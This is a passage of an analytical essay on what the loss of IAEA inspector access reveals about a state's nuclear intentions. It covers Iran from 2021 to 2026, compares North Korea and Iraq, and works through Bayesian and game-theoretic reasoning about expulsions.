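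These extra months were of limited use to other governments. Inspectors can count uranium at a known plant, but much of the work on explosives and detonators involves no nuclear material and can be done in an ordinary military workshop. If Iran had moved weapons-grade uranium out of the enrichment plants, other governments would have had to find it before they could act against it, as with North Korea's plutonium after 2003.

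### American judgments about Iran's intentions

American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in late 2003. In their joint threat assessment of March 2025 (ODNI, 2025), they still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme. They added that pressure on him to do so had probably grown, and that more open public discussion of nuclear weapons had emboldened those in the government who wanted them.

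The agencies had also become less reassuring about preparatory work. Early in 2024 they said that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a testable nuclear device, but the Congressional Research Service found no such statement in their later assessments. The agencies could drop it and still conclude that Iran was not building a weapon, because a government can do research that would shorten the time needed to build a bomb without having decided to build one.

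Critics thought the agencies gave too much weight to the absence of an order from Khamenei. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies asked why Iran had invested so much in its programme if it was not building a weapon, according to Fox News' *Trump threatens Iran over nukes*. Michael Makovsky, head of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, said that Iran had taken enrichment about as far as it could and that opportunity was now what mattered. The American ambassador to the IAEA had said in 2023 that Iran's nuclear expansion had "no credible peaceful purpose".

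Makovsky's point about opportunity is strong. With a breakout time of about a week, Khamenei could have changed his mind and had the material before foreign analysts noticed. It is harder to infer a decision to build from Ben Taleblu's question. Iran's leaders had repeatedly offered to reverse their breaches in return for sanctions relief, and a larger stock of 60 per cent uranium gave them more to trade. They could also have wanted the option of a bomb without deciding to make one. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, considered an Iranian breakout attempt "unlikely" even with a breakout time of less than a year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

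### When an alarm should have sounded

Each reduction in monitoring followed something Iran could present as a provocation. Iran ended the extra inspections under a law about sanctions, took down the Karaj cameras after sabotage, removed the 27 cameras after a censure, and barred inspectors after another Western-led rebuke. These steps were all consistent with a government that wanted leverage, but also with one that was preparing a secret plant and needed excuses. Grossi told CNN in June 2022 that he failed "to grasp the end game", according to The Iran Primer (2022).

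Governments could agree about each of the four steps and still disagree about whether to be alarmed, because the combined weight of weak signals depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a government put the odds of an Iranian breakout at 1 to 20, and thought each step 1.5 times as likely if Iran was planning one than if it was not. If the steps were independent evidence, the odds would rise to about 1 to 4 (1.5 to the fourth power is about 5). But all four came out of the same quarrel over sanctions and inspections. If they amounted to one piece of evidence, the odds would rise only to about 1 to 13.

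Karaj was the most suspicious of the four steps. Iran had announced the other three, but at Karaj it kept inspectors away from the damaged cameras for more than two months, could not produce the missing storage unit, gave several explanations, and built centrifuges in the meantime. However, the sabotage gave Iran a real reason to distrust equipment in the building, and many of the new machines seem to have gone to Fordow. The episode gave stronger grounds for demanding access, as the United States did, than for concluding that Iran was pursuing a bomb.

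If the concern was time to respond, the start of 60 per cent enrichment in April 2021 was a better moment for an alarm than the removal of cameras 14 months later. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the JCPOA in the White House, said that its one-year breakout time was meant to let other countries organise a response, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran had begun enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, and by March 2022 at the latest most of that breakout time was gone. Inspectors saw and reported the enrichment as it happened. When the cameras were removed, a response that took months was already too slow.

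Other governments held back in 2021 because they were trying to revive the JCPOA and a confrontation might have led Iran to end the access that inspectors still had. The threat of a special Board meeting led Iran to allow cameras back at Karaj in December 2021, but the Board's censure six months later led it to remove many more. Two episodes are too few to show that threats work better than votes, but they help explain why the Board took no action in November 2023 after Iran had barred the inspectors. Iran could keep reducing monitoring partly because, at each step, other governments did not want to lose what remained.

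Governments could have agreed to raise an alarm whenever Iran's breakout time was shorter than the time they needed to respond. That alarm would have gone off by March 2022 and continued for more than three years, until Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025. In spring 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had still not decided to build a bomb.

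## Iran since June 2025: access lost through war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, and Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran did not expel them, although Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* states that Iran asked them to leave. The agency is the better source on why it withdrew its own staff.

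The UN also pulled its inspectors out of Iraq before the bombing in December 1998, and their departure was poor evidence of Iraq's intentions. In Iran's case, other governments have had to interpret its later refusal to let inspectors into any of the nuclear sites damaged in June 2025.

### The June 2025 attacks and the Cairo arrangement

The Board's finding concerned an old dispute, Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The new plant, which was not part of that dispute, was Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, and Iran agreed to give inspectors immediate access. The agency planned a visit for 13 June but cancelled it when the attacks began.

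Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The Israeli and American strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors already knew about. Less than a week after the American strikes, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Grossi of malicious intent for asking to visit the bombed sites, according to Radio Farda. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the agency, UN News (2025) reported, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July.

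Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He asked for a special report on its enriched uranium and offered to discuss how inspectors could safely reach the damaged plants. At the end of July the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency aimed to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so a check was already overdue. Inspectors returned in late August, but only to the power reactor at Bushehr.

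On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites. Iran agreed to report on the damaged plants and the material in them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran's Supreme National Security Council warned that the arrangement would end if Iran or its nuclear sites faced new hostile measures.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had already announced on 28 August that they would restore the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* explains that no state could veto this step. Only a new Security Council resolution could have prevented it, and on 19 September just four members voted for one. The Europeans had offered a delay if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and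 dealt with its highly enriched uranium. They said Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran declared the Cairo arrangement void but did not formally notify the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In October and November, Iran still let inspectors into 7 of the 13 facilities that the attacks had not damaged. On 20 November, the Board asked Grossi to report regularly on Iran's enriched uranium, including its location. Iran formally cancelled the arrangement the same day.

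The cancellation did not end all access either. By 27 February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not entered any damaged site, and Iran had sent no report on what was left there.

### The war of 2026 and the referral

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Grossi had attended talks between American and Iranian negotiators two days earlier, and the two sides had planned technical discussions for the following week. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026).

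The agency stopped its inspections for a second time. Its next account of the damage, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), relied on commercial satellite images and Iran's own reports. The images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage at a heavy water plant and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors worked at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June and went back in September. Iran has not let them into any other facility since the war began, so the agency can no longer inspect even the undamaged sites that it could still visit in February.

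Diplomacy briefly seemed likely to reopen Iran's closed sites to inspectors. In June, Grossi said that a US-Iran memorandum required Iran to grant access, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. On 10 June, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Over the next three months, Iran sent the agency no information about any of its nuclear facilities or material.

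On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The formal ground for the referral was the breach found in June 2025, before the attacks. Under the agency's statute, the Board "shall" report such a breach, but it had postponed doing so three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In a joint statement, published as the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to comply.

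After a similar referral in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran did not. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action as unlikely this time because Russia and China can veto it. The earlier sanctions were also already back in place. Ali Vaez of Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

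In a report of 13 November, Grossi encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return (AFP, in Arab News). Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. When the Board met on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, Reuters, 2026). On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (*Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, The Times of Israel, 2026).

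### The missing uranium and the Isfahan plant

The agency's last figures for Iran's stock of enriched uranium gas are for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began:

| Enriched up to | Amount of uranium |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg |
| 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg |
| 20 per cent | 184.1 kg |
| 60 per cent | 440.9 kg |

Most of the attention has gone to Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records, so the figure is reliable for June 2025. Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed how much of the uranium survived or where it is now. By November 2026 the agency had not checked this material for 17 months.

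Iran may have moved some of its enriched uranium before the bombing began. On 25 June 2025 Grossi said that Araghchi had written to him that Iran had taken "protective measures", without explaining what they were, according to Africanews' *IAEA chief suggests Iran could rebuild nuclear infrastructure* (2025). Before the war of 2026, the agency and Western governments believed that most of the 60 per cent uranium was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. In March Grossi said that a significant amount was probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The agency has said that it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. If the amount there is close to 200 kg, the agency does not have even a tentative location for about 240 kg, which would be enough for five bombs.

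Inspectors knew before the attacks that Iran stored uranium in the Isfahan tunnels. In early February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance, and the agency asked to check the material inside. Iran answered that the tunnels had been illegally attacked and that normal inspections were untenable. Workers could have been removing uranium or protecting the entrance against another strike, and the satellite images could not show which. The war began three weeks later.

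Diplomats have told Reuters they believe the new enrichment plant is in the same complex, but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts and status remained unknown, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attackers had struck the plant, but did not say whether it had contained nuclear material. In its November report, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, whether it was operating or whether it held any uranium, and it had not seen the design.

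This plant worries the agency because the other three declared enrichment plants are in ruins or badly damaged. Even a small plant that survived near the tunnels could turn the 60 per cent uranium into bomb material. But Iran may never have installed any centrifuges there. Inspectors can learn from a declaration that a plant exists or that a state is preparing one, but they have to visit to learn how far the work has gone.

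The best evidence against an Iranian rush to rebuild came from Grossi in late October 2026. He told the Security Council that the agency had identified no activity since June 2025 aimed at repairing or rebuilding any of the damaged facilities, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. Iranian officials had also said in 2025 that the damage had stopped them from enriching uranium. Restoring Natanz or Fordow would require a great deal of construction, some of which should be visible from above.

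But Grossi's statement covers only the damaged facilities, and the agency has inspected none of them since the attacks. In February the agency had reported activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose it could not confirm. The statement also does not rule out work at a plant whose location the agency does not know, or the assembly of centrifuges in an ordinary building. The agency had lost track of Iran's centrifuges years earlier, so it cannot estimate how many Iran had in storage when the bombing began.

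### Whether inspections would help attackers

Iran argues that inspections could guide new strikes. Gharibabadi said on 15 November that the agency's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Three days later Iran's mission in Vienna said that the information inspectors gathered could help an attacker target Iranian facilities, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but this is unproven.

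Iran's argument has force even without proof that Grossi is a spy. In November 2025 the Board asked him to report the locations and quantities of Iran's enriched uranium, and to send those reports to the Security Council. The United States, which had bombed Iran, sits on both bodies, so if inspectors found the uranium, it would learn through official channels where it was. Even a bare description of a damaged tunnel could help planners choose a heavier bomb or a different entrance.

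The IAEA and Western governments respond mainly with legal arguments. Iran is still a party to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement has no exception for war. Grossi wrote to Iran in February 2026 that it could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of "perceived threats". In October he told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to an AFP report in Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied at the November Board meeting that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

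The law clearly favours the agency, but that does not make Iran's fear unreasonable. Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. On the day they began, he told the Board that no one should ever attack nuclear facilities and cited earlier resolutions that call such attacks illegal. That statement of principle fell short of the condemnation Eslami now demands, but the safeguards agreement does not make inspections conditional on a condemnation.

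The two sides also disagree about whether inspections are physically possible. Najafi said in September that granting safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". The four Western governments replied that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason currently kept inspectors out. The June visit to Bushehr partly supports the Western governments, because inspectors worked there only weeks after Iran had reported the last of several attacks on the site. However, a working power station is much easier to inspect than a collapsed tunnel. Even if inspectors could not safely enter the damaged plants, Iran could have sent a written report on them.

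A Jewish Press editorial dismisses Iran's reasons as pretexts and argues that transparency would protect Iran better than secrecy. Recent events give this argument only limited support. Inspectors were regularly visiting Natanz and Fordow, and were due to visit the new plant, when Israel attacked in June 2025. By the time the second war began, Iran had kept the damaged sites closed to inspectors for eight months. Neither partial openness nor refusal prevented an attack. Full openness might have done better, but Iran had not offered it since 2021.

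### What Iran's refusal reveals

A government hiding a breakout would almost certainly refuse inspections of the bombed sites, but so might one that only wanted to protect its remaining uranium from another strike. Suppose the chance of refusal is 95 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. A refusal then multiplies the odds of a breakout by about 1.2 (0.95 ÷ 0.80), so a foreign government that had put those odds at 1 to 4 should raise them only to about 1 to 3.4. If nobody had attacked Iran, the chance of refusal without a breakout might be 20 per cent, and the same refusal would multiply the odds almost fivefold. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate how the bombing made a refusal weaker evidence of a breakout.

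The attacks may also have directly changed the odds of breakout. They wrecked much of the equipment Iran would need to build a bomb, but may have given its leaders a stronger reason to want one. American agencies had judged that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme, but after his death other governments could not assume that his successors would show the same restraint.

Iran's conduct towards undamaged sites reveals little about why it restricted inspections. Until February 2026 it let inspectors into those sites and kept them out of the bombed ones, as a government worried about new strikes might do. But a government with something to hide would have done the same, because the bombed sites held nearly all the uranium that a breakout would require.

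Iran's failure to take smaller steps is more telling. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the nuclear organisation's headquarters in Tehran, well away from the plant. Iran could also have proposed a report giving the amount of surviving uranium but not its location. The Board had asked for more, but this would have been a useful start and would have told an attacker little. Iran did neither, which counts somewhat against the claim that it is thinking only of security. But this is far from showing a breakout, because a government may also want to keep its enemies unsure how much uranium survived.

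Iran's changing conditions suggest that it is also treating access, and the uncertainty about its uranium, as something to trade. In February it linked fuller cooperation to an end to military threats. In September, Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. By late November it was refusing to negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war formally ended, and it wanted the United States to accept terms that included an end to a naval blockade, reparations and the release of frozen assets, according to Savage Minds. Concern about the safety of a tunnel at Isfahan would not explain the demand for frozen assets. Araghchi said on 21 November that giving up the uranium was a "red line", which may be a firm refusal or an opening position.

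Iran could be guarding the uranium against new strikes, using it as leverage and postponing any decision about a bomb, all at the same time. Inspectors could narrow the possibilities considerably by counting the containers in the tunnels. If they found most of the 440.9 kg with its seals intact, they could show that Iran had not yet used that material for a bomb. If some was missing, they would still have to find out whether Iran had taken it or the bombing had buried or scattered it.

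Members of parliament have meanwhile registered bills for a more drastic step, leaving the NPT. Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the national security committee, said parliament could pass one quickly once the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate on the subject among Iran's elite in November. The bills are weak evidence of a breakout, since Azizi left the decision to others and the threat of withdrawal is useful in negotiations. Leaving would also annoy Russia, which voted against the referral and wants Iran to stay in the treaty. In early December 2026 Iran was still a member, and its leaders had not publicly asked parliament to act.

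## How much the end of access reveals about intent

North Korea, Iraq and Iran ended or restricted outside monitoring in six main episodes between 1998 and 2026. Only North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors in December 2002 looks like the start of building a first bomb.

| Episode | What ended | Stated reason | What followed | Was a breakout under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, October 1998 | All of UNSCOM's work | UNSCOM would not certify Iraq as disarmed | Air strikes, then four years without inspectors | No |
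| North Korea, December 2002 | All monitoring; inspectors expelled | The freeze they monitored was over | Plutonium separated by June 2003, by its own account; nuclear test in 2006 | Probably |
| North Korea, September–October 2008 | Access to the plants at Yongbyon; inspectors stayed nearby | The United States had kept it on the terrorism list | Access restored after three weeks | No, but it already had the bomb |
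| North Korea, April 2009 | All monitoring; inspectors expelled | The Security Council had condemned its rocket launch | More reprocessing and a second test | It already had the bomb and went on to make more plutonium |
| Iran, 2021–2023 | Extra monitoring, 27 cameras, experienced inspectors | Sanctions and Western rebukes | A growing stock of 60 per cent uranium | No, according to American intelligence |
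| Iran, since June 2025 | Access to the bombed sites, and since 2026 to nearly all others | Military attacks | No repairs detected; uranium unaccounted for | Unknown |

Iran's intent since June 2025 is uncertain because outsiders cannot check it. In October 2026 Grossi said the IAEA had seen no repairs at the bombed sites. Tulsi Gabbard, a former US director of national intelligence, had told Congress much the same earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). But in November the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

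Six episodes are too few to show how often the end of access leads to a bomb. Even if they were independent and chosen at random, one breakout in six would be compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). But they come from only three countries, all with a record of hiding nuclear work, and each government knew how its last quarrel over inspectors had ended. The table also leaves out states that planned a breakout while keeping their inspectors, and those cases matter just as much to the inference.

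### Revising the odds after an expulsion

Governments can still reason carefully about an expulsion if they make their assumptions explicit. The odds formula given earlier is one form of Bayes' rule, which can also be written as a probability:

chance of breakout after an expulsion = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the chance of a breakout before the expulsion, a is the chance that a state planning a breakout expels its inspectors, and b is the chance that a state with no such plan does so. Suppose that p is 10 per cent, a is 50 per cent and b is 5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The expulsion then raises the chance of a breakout from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent:

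(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.050 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.53

It may be easier to imagine 1,000 states in this position, of which 100 are planning a breakout and 900 are not.

| What the states do | Planning a breakout | Not planning one | Share planning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expel inspectors, if b is 5 per cent | 50 | 45 | 53 per cent |
| Expel inspectors, if b is 20 per cent | 50 | 180 | 22 per cent |
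| Keep inspectors, if b is 5 per cent | 50 | 855 | 5.5 per cent |

If innocent expulsions are four times as common, the same event raises the chance of a breakout to only about 22 per cent. Two governments can therefore agree on everything they know about a country and still disagree sharply about how strongly an expulsion signals a breakout, because they differ on how often states expel inspectors for other reasons.

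Before the Iraq war, many people seem to have thought such reasons were rare. An Arms Control Association article argued for sending inspectors back and denied that Iraq was an immediate threat, but it still assumed that Saddam Hussein was "likely reconstituting certain programs".

The formula also assumes that every state either has a plan or does not. North Korea in 2002 may not yet have chosen between a deal and a bomb, and an expulsion cannot reveal a decision that a government has not made. American intelligence agencies faced a related problem with Iran. In a joint estimate of November 2007, reprinted by the CIA, they judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, but they did not know whether it currently intended to develop nuclear weapons. They added that even a political decision to give up the goal would be "inherently reversible".

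### Breakout programmes that kept their inspectors

Under these assumptions, a state that lets its inspectors stay is still 5.5 per cent likely to be planning a breakout, down from 10 per cent. The chance doesn't fall further because half of the states planning a breakout are assumed to keep their inspectors. Iraq, Syria, Libya and Iran all did secret nuclear work while they were under safeguards.

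Iraq tried to build a bomb for almost two decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities before the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later wrote in an article that the press had speculated for years about secret work but that "no hard information was available". Douglas Hogg, a British foreign office minister, told Parliament in November 1991 that the inspectors' reports had shown no significant diversion, but that Iraq had got round the safeguards (Hansard 1991).

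Iraq planned to use a routine inspection as cover. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make a weapon from safeguarded highly enriched uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. The IAEA inspected that November and found no breach, the London Review of Books (1991) reported. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had meant to divert the uranium after this inspection and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The war began first. Expelling the inspectors in late 1990 would have ruined the plan, which relied on a clean inspection and the months before the next one.

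Syria secretly built a reactor in its eastern desert while the IAEA was inspecting its small research reactor near Damascus. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the agency concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor. Libya, another NPT member, bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls from his work as an inspector that Western intelligence agencies knew a good deal about these dealings. But after Libya gave up the programme in 2003, they were surprised to learn that it also had drawings and instructions for a bomb.

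According to the 2007 American estimate, Iranian military organisations worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003. Twenty years later, inspectors were still asking Iran to explain its activities at two undeclared sites, Varamin and Turquzabad, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024). The American agencies also judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran would probably make any highly enriched uranium for a weapon at secret plants rather than declared ones.

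Inspectors missed much of this work because they mostly visit the places a state has declared. The IAEA can in theory demand a "special inspection" elsewhere. Kelley argues that such a demand can cause a major crisis, so the agency has hardly used this right in about 50 years and has in practice forfeited it. He counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the NPT.

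A state that can hide its work has good reason to keep its inspectors. Their reports on the declared plants reassure other governments, while an expulsion would make those governments look harder for secret plants. The inspectors may also offer some protection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024) thought Israel was unlikely to knowingly strike Iranian nuclear sites with inspectors present, but Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 while the agency was still carrying out inspections there.

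Suppose hiding is so easy that only 10 per cent of states planning a breakout expel their inspectors, instead of 50 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, an expulsion raises the chance of a breakout from 10 per cent to only about 18 per cent. If the inspectors stay, the chance falls only to 9.5 per cent. Governments then learn little from the inspectors' presence or departure, unless the inspectors can also look for undeclared sites.

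### Other reasons for ending access

States also end access to gain something in negotiations. The clearest example is North Korea, which closed Yongbyon to inspectors for three weeks in 2008 and reopened the plants once the United States had taken it off its terrorism list. Iran has also attached conditions to access. In June 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that Iran would settle access to the bombed sites only in a final agreement, after steps such as an actual end to all sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency (2026). A bargaining government has some reason to stop short of a complete expulsion, since it can trade access for concessions only while others believe they might get it back.

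It is harder to tell whether a state is protesting or preparing for breakout. Iran barred experienced inspectors in September 2023, days after a Western rebuke at the IAEA, and called the move retaliation. *Iran vs. the IAEA and the West*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, puts the number at eight and argues that two recent developments probably served as a pretext. The timing does not settle the matter, because Iran would have acted soon after the rebuke whether it was angry or had been waiting for an excuse.

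Domestic politics can also push a government into ending access. Iran cut inspectors' access in February 2021 under a law that parliament had passed after the assassination of a nuclear scientist. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, had called the threatened step an "expulsion of international inspectors". Iran's foreign ministry replied that Iran would stop only inspections beyond ordinary safeguards, and only if other countries did not keep their promises, according to Crisis Group. The ministry's description proved more accurate, because inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants. Such a law is weak evidence of a secret weapons programme, because members of parliament may know little about one even if it exists.

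States that fear an attack may end access to deter it. In April 2025, shortly before talks with the United States, Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, warned that continued threats could lead to "deterrent measures". Space War reported that these included expelling the inspectors and moving enriched uranium to secure locations. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* similarly interprets Iran's suspension of cooperation that summer as an attempt to look close enough to a bomb to discourage more attacks, without openly building one and uniting other countries against Iran.

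Fear of attack is the hardest of these motives to distinguish from an intent to break out, because a government that feared attack and one preparing to build a bomb would both move their uranium to a secret place. Iran briefly closed its nuclear facilities in April 2024, within hours of firing missiles and drones at Israel, because it expected retaliation. FDD raised the concern that the closure might be a rehearsal for a breakout. Grossi said that it had not affected his inspectors' work.

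### When inspections expose a state to attack

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see things that would help an enemy attack it. If that risk is serious enough, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, and a state with nothing forbidden to hide may still refuse inspections.

They model a bargain between a state that might arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring must be good enough that secret cheating does not pay. Their condition, in slightly simplified notation, is:

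δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the state would be armed than caught, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts future gains. The left side is what the state stands to lose. S is the total benefit that the agreement creates, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

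Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1, and δ is 1, so that future gains count in full. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, τ must be at least 44 per cent. If that chance is 15 per cent and nothing else changes, τ must be at least 76 per cent, so others must watch a state more closely if it can arm faster.

Closer monitoring may expose more of the state's military secrets. Beyond some point, the monitoring side would do better to use what it has learned in an attack than to keep the agreement, so there is a limit to how closely the state can be monitored. Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is possible only if monitoring below this limit is enough to deter cheating.

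A state that wants to cheat can do so secretly while inspectors are present, or it can shut them out and arm openly. Shutting them out brings immediate punishment. In Coe and Vaynman's model, it has an advantage only if inspections would otherwise help the other side in a conflict. But in those circumstances, a state with no plan to cheat also has a reason to fear inspectors, so an expulsion is weaker evidence of an intent to cheat.

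States may also refuse inspections to hide a shortage of weapons rather than an illegal stockpile. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed international inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which it could accept only as long as other countries did not know.

Iraq fits the argument well. Its Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors investigating the concealment would also learn how his guards worked. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman write that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved the Office's sites, the presidential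 palaces or similar places.

However, they go too far in claiming that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme until 1995, it wanted to protect illegal trade, and its leaders doubted that any amount of openness would end the sanctions. In late 2002 the danger to Saddam was greater than ever, yet he let the inspectors in. Kelley describes this as a complete reversal, made in a futile attempt to delay an invasion. Fear of exposure made Saddam more reluctant to admit inspectors, but he did so when refusing seemed worse.

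Iran's conduct fits the argument only in part. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 deal gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think access to those bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information. The same reasoning applies strongly to Iran's refusal since June 2025 to show where its uranium is, but less well to the cuts of 2021 to 2023. Iran offered to hand over the sealed camera recordings for sanctions relief, which suggests it cared more about what it could get for them than about what they showed, though the sabotaged workshop at Karaj is the most likely exception.

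Fear that inspections would help an attacker explains little about North Korea's expulsions of inspectors in 2002 and 2009. American satellites had photographed the site the inspectors were watching for years, so their presence added little to what an attacker could already learn. North Korea had a stronger security reason to resist the American demand in 2008 for access to any site in the country.

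Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could reduce the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. The IAEA is meant to play that role, but a state that believes its enemies read the inspectors' reports will not trust it. Better technology can also help. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union rejected inspections "anytime, anywhere" as too dangerous to their own secrets. They eventually agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles, with a factory sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. If monitoring exposes so little, it is harder for a state that ends it to claim that it was protecting itself from attack.

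### The cost of expelling inspectors

Expelling inspectors is strong evidence that a state plans a breakout only if states without such a plan would lose more than they gain by doing it. Suppose a state that expels inspectors loses 10 units through reduced aid and new sanctions. A state planning a breakout gains 30 from working unobserved, and one that only wants concessions gains 12 in bargaining power. Both will expel their inspectors, so other governments cannot tell from the expulsion which state is planning a breakout. If the loss rises to 20, only the state planning a breakout still gains from expelling them.

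This is the logic of costly signalling, which Fearon (1997) applied to foreign policy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. He distinguished two ways leaders can make a message credible. They can "sink costs" by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, or "tie hands" by making a commitment that their own public would punish them for abandoning. A government may expel inspectors for practical reasons, without wishing to send a message, but others can still learn from the consequences it was willing to accept.

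North Korea lost little by expelling inspectors in 2002, because the oil shipments it might have lost had already stopped. In 2009 it lost more, because it gave up energy aid and the Six-Party Talks. Its public promises to reprocess its fuel probably bound it less than they would have bound a democracy, where voters can punish a leader who backs down.

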